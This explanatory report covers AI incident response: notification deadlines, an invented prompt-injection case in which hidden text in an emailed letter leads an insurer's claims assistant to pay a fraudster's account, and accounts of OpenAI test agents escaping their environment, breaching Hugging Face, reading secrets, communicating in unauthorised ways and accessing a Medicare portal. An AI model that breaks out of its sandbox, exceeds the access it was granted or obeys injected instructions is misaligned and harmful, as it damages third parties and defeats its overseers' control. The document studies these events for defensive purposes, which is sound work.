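| EU financial resilience law (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, to their supervisor | For a major incident, 4 hours after classifying it as major and normally within 24 hours of learning of it | 17 January 2025 |
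| EU cyber security directive (NIS2) | Important organisations in listed sectors, to a national authority or response team | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | 18 October 2024, through national laws |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the market surveillance authority | 15 days at most, and 2 days in some cases | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| US health privacy law (HIPAA) | Health insurers and care providers, to affected people | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery | September 2009 |
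| US critical infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | Covered companies, to CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | The date set by CISA's final rule |
| California's frontier law | Developers of frontier models, to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |

Customers have a separate right to be told about some breaches. Under the GDPR, an organisation must tell affected people without undue delay if a breach is likely to put them at high risk. Some American states set a fixed number of days and others require notice without unreasonable delay, so a company with customers in ten states may have several deadlines for the same incident.

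The EU AI Act's reporting duty covers only serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024) requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it. Some deadlines are shorter, down to two days, depending on the type and severity of the incident (Jones Walker, 2025). The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) offers a form that providers can use to prepare.

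According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it can't reach the provider, which includes getting no answer within 24 hours. The authority then has seven days from notification to take appropriate measures. The risk of taking on these obligations is another reason to test the provider's emergency number in advance.

The reporting duty's start date is not entirely clear. A published copy of the EU AI Act's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) explains that the Omnibus left this date unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates. But Cuatrecasas reports that the Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A provider could argue that it has no "high-risk" system to report on until those rules apply, but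 it should get legal advice before relying on this.

No general law sets a deadline for telling the provider of a rented model about an ordinary attack, so the contract must set one. Nelson and colleagues note that new notification laws appear frequently. Existing deadlines may change too. In November 2025, for example, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting personal data breaches from 72 hours to 96. A playbook should therefore show when a lawyer last checked each deadline against the official text.

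### A Saturday at the insurer

In an invented incident, someone emails the insurer on Friday evening with a letter that appears to come from a repair firm. The letter gives new bank account details and includes hidden text, addressed to the model, claiming that staff have verified them. The insurer's software files the letter with other correspondence about the firm. On Saturday morning the assistant handles six genuine claims for repairs by that firm, retrieves the letter each time, and sends a total of 2,340 euros to the wrong account. The payment function allows the transfers because the policies cover the repairs and each payment is under 500 euros.

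| Time | What happens | Who decides | What they use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | An alert shows payments for several customers going to one new account | Nobody yet | Payment log |
| 09:18 | The duty security officer can't explain the payments and withdraws the payment permission | Duty security officer, alone | Off switch in the deployment record; the rule on two unexplained payments |
| 09:30 | A trained colleague takes command, declares an incident and stops the deletion of logs at the insurer and the provider | Incident commander | Call list; contract |
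| 10:00 | Claims staff take over small claims, and the bank tries to recall the money | Duty claims manager | Fallback in the deployment record |
| 10:40 | The team finds the same letter in all six runs, with no change of model or instructions | Incident commander | Logs; version entries in the deployment record |
| 11:15 | An engineer copies the document store, then hides the letter from searches | Head of claims software | Data sources in the deployment record |
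| 12:00 | Testers begin repeating one claim on a test copy | Incident commander | Saved prompt and documents |
| 14:30 | The lawyer works out which authorities to notify | Lawyer | Payment details; list of deadlines |
| 16:00 | Staff phone the six customers and the repair firm | Lawyer, with the press officer | Prepared messages |

The duty officer acted eight minutes after the alert, without knowing whether the cause was fraud, a software fault or a bank's mistake. If she had waited until Monday, the daily cap would have allowed up to 7,660 euros more in wrongful payments. She left the rest of the assistant running because staff read its letters before sending them. At 10:40, when the team learned about the false account number, the commander also told staff to hold any draft that mentioned bank details.

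The deployment record saved time by showing the off switch, the fallback and the expected versions. It also showed that anyone could email documents, but not that the assistant searched one sender's documents while handling another person's claim, which took the engineer half an hour to work out. The team then followed Nelson and colleagues' advice to look beyond the known targets. They searched the whole store and found a second false letter, about another firm, that the assistant hadn't yet used.

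In the afternoon's tests, the assistant chose the wrong account in 31 of 40 attempts with the complete letter, in 9 of 40 with only the visible text, and in none without the letter. A filter for hidden text would therefore have reduced the errors but not eliminated them. The underlying design fault was that the payment function accepted whatever account number the model supplied.

The lawyer found that the payment references contained the customers' names and claim numbers, which the fraudster could read on a bank statement. To be safe, she counted the GDPR's 72 hours from the first alert, so her deadline was 09:10 on Tuesday. She sent the data protection authority a first notice on Monday and promised details later, as the regulation allows. The loss was far too small to make this a major incident under DORA, and the assistant probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act. Under its contract,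 the insurer also had two working days to tell the provider about the attack.

#### Repair, restart and a new test

On Monday the software team changed the payment function to accept account numbers only from records that staff maintain. A clerk must now review payments to any other account. The team also restricted the assistant's searches to documents from the claim it is handling, deleted both letters from the document store and rebuilt the index. Nobody asked the provider to retrain the model.

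The red team then planted ten different letters in the test copy and made 300 attempts, none of which sent money to the wrong account. By the rule of three, the true rate for attacks like these is probably below 1%, though ten letters are a small sample of what a fraudster might write. The testers also ran the 100 past claims, and seven now had to wait for a clerk because the customers had changed banks. The claims manager accepted this delay.

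A senior manager approved the restart for Wednesday, with a daily cap of 1,000 euros for the first two weeks. During those weeks, a clerk checked every payment against the staff records. Microsoft recommends such a watch period after each repair, with the conditions for ending it set in advance. The insurer's conditions were 100 correct payments in a row and no unexplained account numbers.

The bank recovered half of the money, which left a loss of 1,170 euros. Containment took four days of overtime and cost 1,600 euros, more than that loss. It was still worthwhile, because one more day of payments could have cost 5,000 euros.

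The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding the review within one to two weeks and looking for weaknesses in the system instead of someone to blame. In its review, the insurer corrected the data sources entry in the deployment record and added the ten letters to the regression suite. It also found that the original red team had counted a payment as wrongful only if the policy didn't cover it, so nobody had tested whether a valid payment could reach the wrong person. The next exercise will start by testing that.

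## Do dedicated response teams limit the damage?

In the invented example, the insurer's duty officer limited Saturday's loss by stopping payments before she understood them. It is much harder to find out what a response team achieved in a real incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the website for sharing AI models. The public record of this incident is unusually full, and both companies published accounts of how they responded.

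### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The times below are in UTC, where the companies gave a time.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | A first alert; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | | A second alert; staff shut down the affected service, and tests resume on 7 July |
| 9 July, 02:28 | Earliest action it could later reconstruct | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A production machine first discloses confidential data | |
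| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action it could reconstruct | |
| Week of 13 July | Detects the intrusion and contains it | |
| 16 July | Tells the public | |
| 17 July | | Contacts Hugging Face as a worried customer |
| 19 July, 12:03 | | A third alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | Starts stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Confirms that the evidence matches | Realises that its own agents were involved |
| 21 July | | Tells the public |

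Accounts of the case differ slightly on dates. Fortune (2026) dates the start of the attack to 9 July, whereas OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11 July, after two days of preparation elsewhere. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a conference talk by OpenAI, puts the first contact on 16 July, a day earlier than the company's written report does.

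Hugging Face found the intrusion with the help of a language model that separates real signals from daily noise in its security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A combination of signals revealed the break-in. The company then closed the weakness the agents had used, removed their access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It did this without knowing who was behind the attack or which model the agents used.

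The damage was limited but not trivial. The agents ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the test they were trying to pass (Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*).

It is unclear how much damage the response prevented. OpenAI credits Hugging Face with stopping the activity, but Hugging Face's disclosure dates the detection only to "earlier this week". Responders may have interrupted the agents on 13 July, or the agents may have almost finished by then. The evidence that the clean-up worked is better. A week later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials during its own investigation and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

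The timing was also unlucky, as about two thirds of the actions fell on Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover had been weak. OpenAI's three alerts also all came at weekends.

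### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

After containing the intrusion, Hugging Face had to find out what the agents had touched. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's later report, which covers about 17,600 actions, in some 6,280 groups, recovered from logs the agents had left behind. Most of the actions failed, but an investigator still had to check which ones had worked. At one minute per action, one person would need more than seven working weeks to read the whole log.

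Hugging Face gave the log to AI analysis agents, which rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, but it has not published a comparison with human analysts or an error rate for the agents.

Hugging Face first tried this analysis with leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish a responder studying an attack from a criminal planning one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

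Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it. This is sensible, and the insurer could do it in an afternoon by giving a candidate model the saved logs from its red-team exercise.

Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* reports that NVIDIA cited the breach when it launched an alliance to promote open models for defenders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that in some cases open models might help attackers more. One incident can't settle that argument, but it does show that responders need a model that will read attack data. They could use an open model or arrange special access to a commercial one in advance. OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, though only after the intrusion.

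### Why OpenAI made the connection later

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. After the alert on 27 June, its responders traced the unusual activity to a cyber security test, and the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July the responders found signs that someone had gained administrator access to an internal service. They took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known weakness. But they treated the problem mainly as a fault in that service and allowed the tests to restart two days later.

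Some of the missing information was already inside the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in late May an internal team saw agents communicating in unauthorised ways and reaching the internet. The leaders of the July response didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response.

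OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later concerned OpenAI's internal systems, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. The companies found the connection when they compared evidence on 20 July. Both had found the same stolen credentials, and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Either company alone might have taken much longer to work out what had happened.

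Even after the third alert, OpenAI took five and a half hours to start shutting down the tests. In the meantime, the agents read 956 secrets, such as access keys, from one of OpenAI's own storage services. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July it found another version still running. A complete list of where each model was running would have helped, as it would at any company with many agents.

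IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts the blame partly on gaps in monitoring and governance. The changes OpenAI announced address both:

- Monitoring software should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts go to someone on call at any hour.
- If the people on call can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
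- A new protocol will define which behaviour staff must escalate, and which teams must join the response.
- The protocol will also name who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

Under the 30-minute rule, staff have to justify letting a suspicious test continue, which reverses the decision of 27 June. It resembles the insurer's rule that two unexplained payments are enough to stop the rest. OpenAI was still developing parts of the protocol when it published the list in August. A written rule will help only if people follow it even when stopping is expensive.

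OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring after studying this intrusion in detail. A fairer test would use an incident that the people who built the monitors had never seen.

### The Medicare portal

An earlier case went much more slowly. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent read some internal program files and settings and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

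Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline that shows how long each step took, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

| Stage | Time taken | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | Monitoring at either organisation |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government | At least 29 days | A rule on when to notify outsiders |
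| From the email to the first person who read it | About 36 hours | A contact that someone watches at all hours |
| From the first reading to confirmation of the flaw | 4 days, including a weekend | Technical evidence in the first message |

OpenAI had found the access by 12 August, while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address where members of the public report security problems. The agency checked that inbox once a day. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

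Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's delay and wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the access. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, he said the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and is reviewing tests back to November 2025.

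The agent seems to have done little harm, but the flaw it used stayed open for almost three months. Kwon described the breach as "not super sophisticated", so someone malicious might have found the same way in. The agency could have closed the flaw if it had been told promptly.

### What can two cases show?

The comparison seems to favour a prepared team, but the two intrusions were so different that preparation may not explain the outcomes. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and was already investigating when OpenAI got in touch, while Services Australia learned of its breach from an email 83 days later. The agents at Hugging Face took more than 17,000 actions over several days, whereas the Australian breach was one agent's brief visit to a statistics portal, which either organisation might have missed.

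We also can't estimate how often response teams succeed from two published cases, because companies may not announce an incident that was stopped early and can't announce one that nobody noticed. Both cases involved experimental agents from the same company, and neither involved a deployer whose own assistant had gone wrong, which is the insurer's concern.

The cases show that individual steps in a response can fail separately. OpenAI had alerts but misjudged them. It later had a record of the Medicare access but did not pass it on for weeks. Services Australia could receive reports but had no one reading them overnight. Any of these failures could happen at an organisation with excellent engineers, and each is fairly cheap to fix.

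These cases are much weaker evidence for setting up a separate AI team. Hugging Face credits its security staff and colleagues across the company, and does not mention a dedicated AI response team. OpenAI had far more AI expertise than almost any deployer and a plan for AI safety incidents, but the relevant knowledge did not reach the people in charge. This supports having specialists and ordinary responders work on the same incident from the start.

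The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed, says the measures that worked included replacing credentials on a large scale and using AI to rebuild the timeline. Both seem well chosen, but nobody can rerun the incident without them, so the claim that they worked rests on expert judgement.

### How many organisations have rehearsed?

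Few organisations seem to have practised for an AI incident. ISACA, the professional association, found in its 2026 State of Cyber survey that 71% had never run an exercise for one. Only 3% had mature, formal runbooks (written instructions), and 30% had not started work on their response, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

The magazine does not give the number of respondents. It attributes several other results to European professionals, so the 71% may describe Europe rather than the whole world. ISACA's *State of Cybersecurity 2025-2026* (2025), the previous edition, had more than 3,800 respondents, including 740 in Europe. If the new European sample is about as large, chance would shift the figure by only three or four percentage points. Self-selection is a bigger source of uncertainty, because people who join a professional association and complete its survey may work for better-prepared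 organisations than average. ISACA also sells training and recommends a maturity model from an institute it owns, so it benefits from evidence of poor preparation.

The survey's AI incident scenarios include phishing and fraud by criminals using AI, as well as leaks from a company's own AI systems. A bank that had rehearsed its response to a fake video call from its chief executive would presumably count as having run an exercise, even if it had never practised switching off an AI agent. The share of organisations that have rehearsed a failure of their own AI systems is therefore probably below 29%.

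In the European results of ISACA's separate AI Pulse Poll, only 21% of respondents said they could halt an AI system within half an hour. Some of them may be too optimistic, since OpenAI took more than five hours to stop its tests after an alert. Much of that time presumably went on understanding the problem. A tabletop exercise that starts with an ambiguous alert would reveal this kind of delay, which a test of the off switch alone would miss.

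### Evidence from breach costs

With so few AI cases, the best numbers come from data breaches in general. For IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, the Ponemon Institute interviews staff at several hundred recently breached organisations and estimates what the breach cost them. Two editions compared organisations by how they had prepared.

| Edition | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A response team and a tested plan, against neither | Average cost of $3.26 million, against $5.92 million |
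| 2023 | High against low levels of response planning and testing | Average cost lower by $1.49 million |
| 2023 | A response team and a tested plan, against neither | 54 days less to find and contain the breach |

These are large differences. The 2023 edition also found that organisations that tested a plan but had no formal team found and contained breaches almost as quickly as those with both. If that is right, practising the plan matters more than having a formal team, and a small deployer with a call list could get much of the benefit by rehearsing twice a year.

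However, the organisations chose whether to have a team. Those that did probably also had better backups, more complete logs and managers who took security seriously, any of which would reduce the cost of a breach. The comparison doesn't separate these effects from the effect of the response team. It also partly confuses cause and effect, since an organisation that has just had an expensive breach may describe its planning as poor.

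Another problem is that the study covers only organisations that had a breach. If a good team stopped half of its potential breaches before any data was exposed, those successes would not appear in the study, and the team's average cost would be based only on the breaches it failed to stop. This would make response teams look less useful than they are, so we can't assume that the published savings are too high.

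The costs are based partly on interviewees' estimates. Ponemon leaves very large breaches out of its averages and says its sample does not allow ordinary margins of error. IBM, which pays for the study, sells incident response services. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but a company deciding how many responders to hire should treat $1.49 million as a sign of the direction of the effect, not a forecast of its savings.

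Very little of this evidence concerns AI. In IBM's 2025 edition, 13% of about 600 organisations, or roughly 80, reported a breach of an AI model or application. Of these, 97% said they had lacked proper access controls for AI. Even if half of the 80 had a dedicated AI response team, which seems very unlikely, the groups would be too small to show anything but a huge difference in cost. The average breach in these studies costs millions, whereas the insurer's false letter cost it less than 3,000 euros, including overtime, so a percentage saving on such breaches may not apply to incidents like the letter.

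### Evidence from insurance claims

Insurance claims avoid one weakness of these interviews, because they record losses for which someone asked for payment. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan has compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. In its 2023 analysis, hardening, which means removing unnecessary functions and insecure settings from computers, had the strongest association with fewer incidents. Companies that did this were more than five times less likely to have an incident. In later work, the broker found that companies that rehearse their response were also somewhat less likely to have a serious incident.

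The result for rehearsals is easier to explain as a correlation than as cause and effect. Careful companies may both rehearse and do many other things well, in which case the rehearsal is partly a marker of good security. A rehearsal should help a company recover from an intrusion, but it does little to stop one from starting. It may still have some direct effect, by revealing weaknesses that the company then repairs or by stopping small intrusions from growing into serious incidents.

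Claims data also have limitations. A company claims only if its loss exceeds the deductible, so a response team that keeps losses small may keep an incident out of the data. Many cyber insurance policies provide a specialist response firm, so their holders have access to a response team even if they don't have their own. Companies also report their own preparations when they apply for cover, so they have a reason to exaggerate them. An insurer could check some of the answers, for example by asking for the date and written results of the last exercise.

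### Has anyone tested a dedicated AI team?

No published study appears to separate the effect of a dedicated AI response team from that of a good general security team. The breach-cost and insurance studies do not cover AI teams, the surveys measure preparation rather than results, and there are no public case numbers for Carnegie Mellon's team.

Measuring whether dedicated teams limit damage would be difficult because serious incidents are rare and companies with AI teams have unusual systems. A large company could instead study alarms, which are much more common, by adding an AI specialist to the on-call team in a randomly chosen half of its weeks. It could record how long each alarm took to contain, how often responders stopped a healthy system, and whether a later review confirmed their diagnosis. The general responders would need the same logs and authority to stop systems every week.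 Otherwise the company would be measuring the effect of better tools or clearer permission, which it could provide without hiring anyone.
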